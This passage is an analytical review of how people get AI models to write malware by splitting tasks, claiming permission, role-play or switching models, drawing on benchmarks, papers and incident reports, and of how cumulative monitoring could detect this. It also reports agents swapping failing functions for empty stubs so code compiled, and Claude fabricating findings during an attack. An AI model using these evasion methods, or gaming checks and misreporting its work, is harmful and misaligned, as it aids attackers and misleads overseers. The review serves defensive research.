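The original code consisted of 1,448 files. If a model had a 99% chance of translating each one correctly, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right in one attempt would be about one in two million. Sumner instead had agents check and correct the code repeatedly. He writes that none of it worked when the agents finished the first version. The next checks found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents. Once the program ran, other workflows fixed the failures until all the tests passed on six platforms.

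The agents had help planning this. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the original structure. He set the stages, spent about three hours discussing translation rules with the model, and tried the process on three files first. Claude wrote and ran the workflows, and Sumner corrected them when they went wrong. Early on, agents interfered with one another's work. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, they replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Someone had to notice that this removed the errors without solving the problem.

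The conditions were also unusually good, because the existing program served as an exact specification and its tests made more than a million separate checks on some platforms. Testing was therefore about as easy and thorough as it ever is, which is when *n*/*p* works best. Even so, Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced and the team later fixed. Someone with only an idea for a new program would have no original program to compare with and no existing tests.

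Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is some independent confirmation that the port is in use. Sumner is the only source for the time, the cost and the amount of supervision.

### Very small models

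The competence explanation is stronger for models that can run on modest hardware. Hortea and colleagues tested seven freely available models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters to learn whether malware could one day carry its own model instead of contacting one over the internet. They judged that the models still need too much computing power for this to be common today.

Success depended on the combination of a model's size, the formulation of the task and the prompting technique, and did not rise in proportion to size. The formulation mattered more than the prompting technique. Similarly, GPT-3's results depended heavily on how precisely Botacin described each block. The researchers tested separate tasks rather than the assembly of a complete program, so the study does not directly measure the gap between writing the parts and writing the whole. But it suggests that a person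 who knows how to set out the problem can still get much better results from a weak model than someone who does not.

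## Why do safeguards that refuse the whole let the parts through?

A model that can write a whole program may still refuse to. When Pa Pa and colleagues asked ChatGPT for nine malicious programs in 2023, it refused to write three. According to the safeguard explanation, people split a task to avoid such refusals. A model can accept all the parts even when every safeguard works as its developers intended.

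### Harm can lie in the combination

A similar problem arose in privacy long before language models. Organisations removed names from datasets to make people anonymous, but a combination of the remaining details, such as a postcode, a date of birth and an occupation, could still fit only one person. Checking each detail separately does not reveal the problem, because no single detail identifies anyone. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare this with language models, whose answers may be acceptable separately but not in combination.

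A year earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had put the argument in a general form. Let *w* be a harmful program, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ its functions, and *S* the structure that joins them:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

A provider's filter lets through any text in a set *P* of permitted texts. Every function can be in *P* even though the whole program *w* is not. If the user requests the functions in separate conversations, the filter receives each one without the others and without *S*. It can classify every answer correctly and still let through all the code the program needs.

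At its extreme, the argument applies to any text, because every text consists of letters and a useful model must be allowed to write letters. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this case doesn't help an attacker, since anyone who can put the letters in the right order already has the text. The risk therefore depends on how much of the work is writing the parts and how much is designing the structure that combines them. In the GPT-3 experiment, Botacin supplied the structure himself. Someone who lacks his expertise could ask a model for the structure too, but a request for the plan of a harmful program is more likely to reveal its purpose than a request for one function.

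Whole programs can also be hard to judge. Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but malware detection faces a practical version of the problem. Separate functions add another difficulty, because a reviewer can know exactly what a function does and still not know what it will be used for.

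### Why no threshold on single requests avoids both errors

Suppose a classifier scores every request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the model refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Developers can lower the threshold to block more harmful requests, but the model will then refuse more ordinary programmers too. A threshold can work fairly well for whole programs, because a request for malware looks visibly different from a request for a program that reports the weather.

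A malware writer and a legitimate developer may send the same request for a dual-use function. The classifier gives both requests the same score, so the model must answer both people or neither. If one in 10,000 requests for the function comes from someone writing malware, refusing them all blocks 9,999 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

Refusing some of these requests at random does not solve the problem. If a model refuses each of ten functions with probability *r*, independently, the chance of getting all ten at the first attempt is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. With *r* at 10%, that chance is 35%. To reduce it to 1%, the model would have to refuse 37% of the requests, and it would refuse identical requests from ordinary programmers at the same rate. The person writing malware could still ask again, write the missing function by hand or try another model.

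Harmful and harmless requests are not always identical. Some functions have few legitimate uses, so refusing them blocks little legitimate work. Specific details can also reveal a harmful purpose. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that adding the actual file or value to a neutral step could make a filter readily refuse it. Where harmful and harmless requests differ, a better classifier can miss fewer harmful ones and wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones, but it can't separate requests that are the same.

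### How often did models reject split tasks?

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when someone spreads a request for malicious code over a conversation. Their benchmark covers 13 threat categories. They used language models to write 1,821 direct requests, 5,430 versions reworded to get past safeguards, and 3,601 multi-turn prompts, each a conversation that divides a harmful task into up to five requests. Each request in a conversation is labeled with how harmful the conversation has become by that point, on a four-step scale from benign to malicious.

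The closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, rejected between 13.0% and 54.5% of the test prompts on average, and the open ones rejected between 2.5% and 49.0%. These ranges do not isolate the effect of splitting a task, because the test sets seem to mix single requests with conversations. Zhou and colleagues also compared the two and found that GPT-4o's rejection rate was 45.0 percentage points lower for conversations than for single requests. The drop was 37.5 points for a Claude Haiku model and 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. These were the largest drops among the models they tested, most of which date from 2024.

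### What the rejection rates measure

Even these differences do not isolate the effect of splitting. Zhou and colleagues also applied other jailbreak strategies to the requests within each conversation, so a model may have accepted some of them because of their wording. The single requests also appear to include reworded ones, which makes the comparison fairer. But the researchers chose the strategies at random, so the two sets of prompts may not be equally persuasive. A cleaner test would present the same tasks whole and in parts, without rewording either.

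The conversations also differ from the case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, in which a filter receives each function without the others. Here the model received the earlier requests along with each new one, and the purpose often became clearer towards the end. A model that accepted such a conversation had much of the relevant information and failed to act on it. This is a worse result than missing a hidden purpose, but training might improve it.

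Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public sets of prompts that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. Only *MoCHA* had multi-turn prompts, and none of the 13 reported a standard measure of how far raters agree on what counts as a refusal. Young and Moody also warn that refusal rates from different sets are not comparable. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, for example, the smallest Qwen model rejected all 36 coding requests taken from an older set, AdvBench, but only 8% of the prompts in their own benchmark.

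A missing refusal does not mean that the model wrote working code either. In JAWS-Bench, another of the sets that Young and Moody reviewed, coding agents accepted 61% of written requests for malicious code on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. Zhou and colleagues counted rejections and did not test whether the accepted parts worked together. Functions from an accepted conversation can still be wrong or not fit together, for the same reasons that harmless programs fail.

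### Do newer models still accept the parts?

Results from 2026 suggest that safeguards that refuse a whole harmful task let its parts through. Kothamasu and colleagues built 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, messaging systems and cloud storage. A language model split each task into about six subtasks on average. Leading closed agents refused the whole tasks at high rates but seldom refused the subtasks and often completed them.

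The researchers also gave each subtask by itself to three guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful. The guard models rated between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks as benign. Kothamasu and colleagues had designed the tasks to split into harmless-looking parts, so this result is not very surprising. It shows that a well-chosen division can make nearly all the parts look harmless to guard models, but it doesn't measure how often the parts of an arbitrary harmful task would. The agents also used tools to act, which is different from writing the functions of a malware program.

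Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, came closer to testing requests made in separate conversations. They had a model turn each of 600 harmful goals from several fields into five neutral questions, then put every question to eight models independently. Another model combined the answers. The models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal, partly refused 7% and fully refused 3%.

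GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and 19.2% in part, the highest partial-refusal rate of the eight models. Liao and colleagues regard partial refusal as the critical failure, because a model may recognise a risk and still give fragments that become useful when combined. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright, and its combined answers were less useful for the harmful goals. This fits the idea that refusing individual questions reduces what an attacker can assemble, although the models differ in many other ways. Language models judged how useful the combined answers were, so the study does not show that anyone could have carried out the goals.

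Within the two model families that the researchers tested at several sizes, larger models could give more useful answers for the harmful goals. Liao and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let *R* be the probability that *k* answers from a model combine into something forbidden, and *R*\* the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. Let Δ be the average amount by which the real model's prediction error on an answer exceeds the ideal model's. Then

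|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

As a model improves, Δ shrinks, and *R* must move closer to *R*\*. If the parts of something harmful are scattered through the training data, a model that reproduces the data more faithfully may provide those parts more reliably.

However, the bound is too loose to predict much. For five answers of 200 tokens each, with an excess error of 0.01 per token, Δ is 2 and the bound is about 2.2, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem also does not imply that the risk rises as models improve, since *R* could approach *R*\* from above. The comparison between smaller and larger models is better evidence, but it covers only two model families.

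### Can training close the gap?

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the weakness they had found by fine-tuning (further training) nine open models on 10,084 examples from their benchmark. The table shows averages calculated from their figures for each model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of new prompts from across the benchmark | 28% | 55% |
| Rejection of prompts from a threat category left out of training | 17% | 40% |
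| Rejection of malicious requests from four outside datasets | 66% | 82% |
| Success on two sets of ordinary programming problems | 63% | 62% |

Some of what the models learned carried over to a type of threat that was not included in this fine-tuning. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, went from rejecting 38% of the prompts in that category to 71%. But on average, the fine-tuned models still accepted most of those prompts.

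Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised rejection rates on outside datasets by up to 32.4%. This figure is meant to be the models' average gain, in percentage points, on the dataset that improved most, but it seems to be miscalculated, because it equals the total gain of all nine models divided by seven. Dividing by nine gives 25.2 points, and the same correction reduces the average gain across the four datasets from 19.7 to 15.3 points. The improvement is still substantial, but all four datasets consist of single requests. The gains show that the models became better at refusing openly malicious requests, and provide no evidence about split tasks from other sources.

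Coding ability held up well, with eight of the nine models losing at most 3.9 points and one improving. But these tests use ordinary programming problems that hardly resemble malware. A model could solve all of them and still refuse a system administrator who needs a dual-use function, the kind of error a more cautious model is most likely to make.

*CyberSecEval 2*, a benchmark that Young and Moody describe, measures this as a false refusal rate, which is how often a model declines harmless security requests that resemble harmful ones. More recent work suggests developers can reduce both errors at once. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a training method that cut unnecessary refusals across five models from an average of 10.5% to 2.7%, and the models also complied with fewer requests for harmful code. Their average score on a set of ordinary coding problems rose from 42%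 to 48%.

This is consistent with the argument about thresholds. The older models were making errors on requests that better-trained models could tell apart. Training can also help a model recognise a harmful purpose that develops over a conversation, as the fine-tuned models did to some extent. But it can't provide information missing from the model's input. If someone requests each function in a new session, the model has only that function to judge, unless the provider connects the sessions.

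### A model that refuses can still help one that complies

A person can also get the parts from different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that mostly complied. They argue that many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work. The capable model can do the difficult work without answering any harmful requests, which leaves only the easy work for the weaker model.

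The main coding experiment consisted of 300 tasks, each to write a program that did its job but contained a deliberate security flaw. For each weaker model, the table shows its best result without help and its result when it worked from code by Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in the experiment.

| Weaker model | Success without help | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
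| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded when used alone. The researchers also had each model do the whole task in steps, without a second model, and this helped little or not at all. The improvement therefore came from combining models with different strengths rather than from splitting the task alone. Both explanations apply here, because the capable model refused and the weaker ones often weren't competent enough.

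The benefit varied widely between models. Llama 2 70B gained about 39 points, while Mixtral's gain of six points could be due to chance. A weaker model has to be good enough to use the help it receives, and the two smaller Llama models mostly were not. A model that can already do much of the task has less to gain. In a second experiment, with 130 tasks that asked for malicious scripts, the best combination succeeded in 22% of cases and the best single model in 11%.

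These success rates are rough. Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, so nobody confirmed by running the code that it would work against a real target. Jones and his co-authors say some of them struggled to assess the code without a model's help. They also did not try hard to jailbreak the capable models, and better jailbreaks might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

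Whatever the exact figures, testing a model alone can miss risk that it adds in combination with others. Claude 3 Opus made several weaker models much more successful without producing anything harmful itself. A developer who tested it alone would have recorded no successes on the first set of tasks and hardly any on the second, and might have concluded that it added almost no risk. The risk from a model can also change after its release, when somebody publishes another model that combines well with it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt therefore recommend that developers test combinations, and keep testing for as long as a model remains in use.

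### How much do harmless answers give away?

Counting harmful answers is a poor way to measure misuse if every answer can be harmless in itself. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) suggest measuring what the attacker learns instead. They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who tries to work out forbidden information from outputs that may all be permitted. A jailbreaker is usually a security adversary, while someone who splits a task is usually an inferential adversary.

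Their measure requires a question with a known correct answer. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

*p*₁ log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Suppose an attacker is 25% confident in the right answer before using the model and 90% confident afterward. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. If the attacker already knew the answer, the leakage would be zero, so the measure leaves out what the attacker could have done without the model.

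The ratio alone would be misleading, because it is nine whether confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% or from 10% to 90%. Multiplying by *p*₁ corrects this. The leakage is about 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, using only questions that a safety filter flagged when they were asked directly. An attacker model questioned a larger model protected by the filter. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, against 0.43 for an established jailbreak method. The filter flagged 0.34 exchanges per attempt for the split questions and 1.15 for the jailbreak. Splitting also did better in the other three comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry was small enough to be chance. Choosing the right answer from a list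 is much easier than assembling a working program, so we can't infer from these results how much leakage a malware project would need.

The same framework expresses the conflict between safety and usefulness mathematically. Suppose a provider wants to guarantee that no attacker can gain more than a fixed amount of forbidden information. If the answers are independent in the sense that the theorem requires, *k* answers leak at most *k* times the limit for one. To keep the total to at most 0.5 over ten requests, the provider must therefore limit each answer to 0.05.

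One way to do this is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.2, the provider can meet a limit of 0.05 by returning the model's answers a quarter of the time and an empty reply otherwise. Ordinary users then also lose three quarters of their answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit: under any such guarantee, a model can be very useful only to people whose questions have little to do with the forbidden information. The guarantee therefore most restricts the model's usefulness to programmers who need the same functions as malware authors.

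The guarantee is stricter than anything providers normally attempt. It has to hold against the best-prepared attacker asking the best possible questions, and for code it would be very hard to estimate how much any one function could reveal. The calculation also assumes that the provider judges each answer without knowing what the same person asked before. With a record of earlier requests, a provider could answer most people normally and withhold functions only when someone's requests begin to form a malicious program.

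## What do the records of real attackers show?

In the experiments described so far, researchers played the attacker. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from companies that develop models or sell security products. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an unusually detailed account based on logs it had collected from AI coding tools. Tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the computers where they run, and many of the logs contain the user's requests and the model's replies.

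The logs have advantages over a model developer's own records because they cover AI tools from several companies, and some were found with the software and stolen data that the work had produced. But the record is incomplete. In one operation, Talos recovered a person's standing instructions and finished tools but no conversation. In another, it had conversations, but they did not directly connect the model to the malicious tools.

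The sample is also biased towards careless people, because the attackers had exposed the material online through their own security mistakes, as Nick Biasini of Talos explains in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Anyone who secured their servers or deleted their logs is missing. Talos describes the corpus as significant but doesn't give the number of logs or people, so its statements about what was common are analysts' judgements, not measured rates. Talos thought at least one of the people was a legitimate researcher, and in other cases it could not tell whether they were researchers or attackers.

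### How much did attackers rely on splitting tasks?

Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, usually because the model complied when a person claimed to have permission. Claims to own the targeted systems were among the most common. Other people said they were working on a security competition or for a programme that pays for reported flaws. Talos also saw people split risky work across sessions and files, which it considers effective but lists as one of several ways around safeguards.

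Some press coverage reversed the emphasis. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) puts splitting in the headline and first sentence, and only later mentions that claims of ownership were the most common method alongside it. Readers who stop at the headline will overestimate how much attackers depend on splitting. A provider that could recognise every split task would still face people who ask for something harmful and say they are allowed to have it.

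Splitting did play a central part in the case of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks without human supervision. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, so that no agent had the whole objective. Talos calls this the core evasion technique, and found little or no sign that a model had objected. The operators carried out a series of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia.

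This fits the safeguard explanation, but Talos does not report whether the same models would have refused the undivided task. The operators also worded their instructions neutrally, which may have helped them avoid refusals. They may have divided the work for practical reasons, as Sumner did when he translated Bun.

### Refusals that came too late

One person in the Talos logs wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic. They seemed to know little about programming and told the model they were testing protection for their home network. The model wrote the software after some questions about the targets. It objected more and more firmly as the person's requests for changes made the real purpose clearer, but by then it had supplied the basic tool. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic.

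Nothing suggests that this person split the task on purpose. People usually develop software through a series of small requests, and here the evidence of harm built up gradually, much as it did in the test conversations of Zhou and colleagues. The late refusals had some effect. The person had to keep persuading the model to fix faults, and Talos does not report that they carried out an attack. But they still had the code the model had written before it refused.

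Some people also switched models after refusals. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help find flaws in apps that handle cryptocurrency, but it kept refusing. The operator then switched to an unrestricted model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The refusals delayed the harm but did not prevent it, because the unrestricted model was capable enough for the job.

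Talos found refusals, sometimes frequent ones, but they were inconsistent. In 64 sessions belonging to a Portuguese-speaking operator, a model declined to attack one live website without written authorisation, but elsewhere accepted a short assurance that the person owned the site.

### Did anyone ask for building blocks?

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case much closer to Botacin's method. A Russian-speaking operator used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware. The model refused direct requests for malicious content, and the operator then mostly asked for what OpenAI calls building-block code, meaning components that are malicious only if someone uses them maliciously. This description is a little generous, because some of the components would have few uses outside security work.

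The case OpenAI describes supports the safeguard explanation, and Botacin's supports the competence explanation. In both cases, a person with technical knowledge had to design the whole program. OpenAI writes that many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others automated routine tasks.

OpenAI found no evidence that the operator gained abilities that publicly available resources could not have provided. Uplift is still possible, because a model may save a lot of time for someone who could have found or written the same code elsewhere. OpenAI could not measure the time saved without knowing how the operator would have worked without the model.

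### Small tasks and a false identity

The following month, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a larger operation by a group that Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks and assign them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic writes that each task looked legitimate on its own.

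Anthropic also writes that "the key was role-play". The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic's account does not separate the effect of this claim from that of splitting the work. But since the attackers needed a cover story at the start, splitting alone was probably not enough. The Talos logs contain the same combination of small tasks and false claims.

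The GTG-1002 case is weaker evidence about building malware, because the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude. It divided up actions, such as searching a network, rather than the functions of a new program.

Both companies could see what people asked their models to do, but much of what they concluded goes beyond that.

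| | OpenAI's building-block case | Anthropic's GTG-1002 case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed on the company's own service | Refusals of direct requests, and component code that the operator revised across conversations | The false identity, the tasks given to Claude, and thousands of requests at peak, at several operations per second |
| Other evidence | Posts about the activity in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups | An investigation that confirmed a handful of break-ins |
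| Inferred | That one operator ran the accounts and probably assembled the components into malware | That a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and that other leading models are probably misused in similar ways |
| Unknown or unpublished | Whether any finished program worked or reached a victim | The evidence for the attribution, and technical traces that outsiders could check |

Anthropic's best-known figure, that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, is an estimate based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Anthropic does not define the unit of work, but it gives two examples of how long stages took. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was below 15% in both examples and could have been as low as 1%.

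These times exclude the work of building the attack software, just as Botacin's 67 seconds excluded his preparation. People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### When the requests go to several accounts or models

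OpenAI's 2025 report also describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts involved in malware development. Each account seemed to concentrate on one kind of task. This could have been a way to hide the larger purpose, or several people may have divided the work. OpenAI does not say which. The accounts' activity overlapped with a known espionage campaign, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had written the malware used in it.

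A developer has even less information to judge by when an attacker sends some requests to its competitors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an extreme case. Researchers at the security company Acronis found an operator who had connected more than ten AI models to tools for finding and attacking targets, and assigned them tasks through messaging apps.

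### Could people leave the engineering to the model?

Many people in the Talos logs gave an agent a goal and let it decide how to divide the work, instead of requesting building blocks themselves. Five of the recorded sessions show a person building a bulk-mail system for tens of millions of addresses. The person called the project list cleaning, but the system sent real messages to old addresses to find out which still worked. Some of these addresses probably came from other companies' customer lists. The model at first described the plan as close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the person claimed to be contacting former users of their own website.

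The model then did nearly all the engineering, sometimes with no more instruction than "u need to do it all". The system had faults throughout the recorded period. According to Google's daily figures, none of the mail passed a standard check of the sender's identity. Gmail eventually limited how much it would accept. The system queued far more mail than it could deliver, its statistics contradicted each other, and its web pages froze or crashed. In a substantial share of the sessions, the model was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

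The person often noticed when something was wrong. One report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The person knew how old address lists behave and found this suspicious, but someone without that knowledge might have accepted it. Talos judged the person to be a fairly advanced mail operator but at most an intermediate programmer, and concluded that the model had greatly extended what they could do in practice. The model made up for limited programming skill, but the person needed to understand bulk mail to catch its mistakes.

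Faulty code can still do damage. A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into tools for stealing login details. Talos found unreliable detection logic in the tools and features that did not work as described. The target list contained 9,180 systems, and the stolen files came from 54 of them, or 0.6%. An attacker who doesn't care which systems they break into can tolerate such a low rate.

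### How much did skill matter?

Talos concludes that a person's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices could produce harmful tools that technically worked, but the tools did little and the novices could not improve them. Skilled people built highly effective tools. This finding is consistent with Botacin's experiment, which also depended on a skilled person.

The finding is plausible but rests on case studies. Talos seems to have judged people's skill largely from the same files that showed their results, so poor results could have made someone look unskilled. It also had no information about what each person could have done without AI. A novice who produces a weak tool may have gained more from the model than an expert who would have built a strong one anyway.

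Anthropic concludes from studies of its own users that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI for tasks such as developing malware. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to assess them, so they may not be typical of all the accounts it banned. According to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*, the least skilled people used about 16 attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

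These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the number of techniques measures how many kinds of things people tried, while Talos judged how well they worked. A novice can ask for much the same things as an expert and get worse results. Orchestration also takes knowledge, because someone has to decide how to divide an attack, which tools to connect and when to distrust the model's reports.

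The pattern Talos found has exceptions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to write and sell ransomware, which is malware that blocks access to a victim's files until the victim pays. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report makes the broader claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Establishing this would require a comparison of what the two groups achieve, which a collection of striking cases can't provide.

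### How much AI-linked malware reaches real computers?

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched data from customers' computers for 405 AI-linked malware files (*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, 2026). Only 12 of them (3%) had appeared on a computer in ordinary use. Most of the rest were demonstrations, files for testing security products, or conventional malware that used the name of an AI product as bait.

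Unit 42 collected the 405 files from its own analysis reports, VirusTotal and published research, including any file in which AI was part of how the malware worked, reached victims or presented itself. The files are therefore not a sample of malware written by AI. They could include a program with "ChatGPT" in its name even if a person had written every line. The search might also have missed malware that someone had assembled from AI-written functions, because ordinary-looking code gives little sign of who or what wrote it. Malware built by the method that Botacin studied may therefore be among the hardest for this kind of search to find.

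The 12 files also represent fewer than 12 separate successes for AI. Unit 42 writes that seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe a model partly wrote, but its list contains eight, which is the number needed to reach 12. The other four are each a different kind of malware, and their connection with AI is sometimes loose. Unit 42 included one because it had arrived alongside AI-themed bait. However, the number of files doesn't show how far each one spread, and a single fake recipe app reached more than 50 organisations.

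FunkSec's author produced seven versions in six days, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can produce several versions in an afternoon by changing a few lines.

The search could also have missed AI-linked malware for several reasons. The data from customers' computers covered only December 2024 to June 2025, so it excluded later infections, although the report appeared in August 2026. The data also came only from the company's own customers, who may be better protected than other people. Finally, Unit 42 identified files by their digital fingerprints, which change whenever the file changes. If someone generated a new variant for each victim, as Botacin's system could have done, those files would not match the ones on the list.

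The count doesn't support the conclusion that Kovacs (2026) draws from it in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, because Unit 42 gives no comparable figure for conventional malware. Public collections contain many test files and failed programs of every kind, so 3% might be low, normal or high.

Unit 42 reports that its products raised an alert for all 12 files, and that none of the 405 required a new detection method. Arctic Wolf, another security company, also found few links to real operations, connecting only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware it examined to sources such as known targeted attacks. But when it collected the samples, signature-based antivirus products, which look for known patterns in files, had missed 39% of them. The two companies' findings are compatible, because Unit 42 also relied on observing what programs do. Arctic Wolf's result suggests that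 newly generated code can get past the simpler checks for a time, as some of Botacin's variants did.

### A mediocre program in a real attack

An AI-written program can be useful to an attacker even if it is not very good. In early 2026, IBM's security researchers found a script on a server during a ransomware attack by a criminal group. The script was a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker return to a computer and give it commands. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* names it Slopoly and calls it mediocre at best, but the group used it to keep access for more than a week.

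IBM observed the script and its use in the attack, but inferred that a model had written it. The code had extensive comments, careful error handling and clearly named variables, which are common in AI-written software. It also contained an unused function and a comment that described the program as more advanced than it was. Together, these features make AI authorship likely, though a tidy human programmer could produce most of them. IBM could not identify the model, but suspected a less advanced one because of the code's quality. A vague request to a strong model might have produced similar code.

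The names in the code made its malicious purpose obvious. IBM concludes that the attacker got past any safeguards the model had. If the model generated the names, the attacker had not hidden the purpose from it by requesting only harmless-looking functions. The attacker may instead have made a false claim to the model or used one that didn't refuse such requests.

It is unclear how much Slopoly contributed to the attack. The group had already broken in with other malware, had several other backdoors on the network, and used Slopoly only in the later stages. IBM could not recover the commands sent through it and thinks the group may have been testing it. The case shows that an established criminal group was willing to use such a program in a real attack, but not that the attack depended on it. According to IT Brew (2026), an IBM researcher expects the poor quality to be temporary.

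### Which cases become public?

By 17 November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. It graded the evidence as confirmed in 146 cases. In another 110, a credible organisation had inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code, as IBM did for Slopoly. The remaining 33 were only suspected. Two or more independent publishers had reported on just 57 of the 289 attacks, so most cases rest on one organisation's account.

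The number of recorded cases rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in 2026, with several weeks of 2026 still to come. Attackers may be using AI more, but companies are also looking for it more closely. The database's compilers warn that they count only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so the figures don't measure how often attacks happened.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. As WDBO reported, Anthropic presents them as the most notable and novel cases it found, not as typical misuse.

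Developers' reports could also make splitting look rarer than it is, because a developer can report only the people it has noticed, and someone whose requests all look ordinary may never attract attention. The Talos logs are less affected by this bias because Talos found them through attackers' mistakes in securing their own machines, not through suspicious requests. For now, the logs are probably the best guide to how attackers get past safeguards, although they don't include a count of how often each method worked.

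## Can a provider recognise a harmful whole from harmless-looking parts?

A provider that judges each request alone will miss many people who split a task, and Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning only partly fixed this. Judging a person's requests together, called cumulative monitoring, catches more split tasks in tests. But malicious users are so rare that even a good monitor can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

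### What a cumulative monitor does

A provider that wanted to find everyone building the weather program could list the program's four functions and check which of them each user had received. Someone who obtained all four over several weeks would stand out, even if none of the requests mentioned the weather. The pharmacist with the refrigerator log might have received Average and Report, but probably not the other two.

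The provider first has to decide what to keep. Whole conversations contain the most evidence, but they also reveal the most about users and take the most storage. A provider could instead keep only the most suspicious messages, a list of what each user has received, or a summary. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method in which a model summarises separate interactions and then summarises the summaries. This lets reviewers look for patterns across far more activity than they could read. The paper presents the method as early research.

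Next, the provider has to link the records. It can group them by conversation, by account, or across accounts that seem to belong together. Wider groups can contain more of a split task, but they are also more likely to include requests from unrelated people.

The monitor then scores what the person asked for, what the model wrote, or what an agent did. Actions can be harder to judge than requests. Copying a file, for instance, may be part of a backup or a theft. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that monitors recognised malicious tasks less often from agents' actions on a computer than from ordinary malicious prompts.

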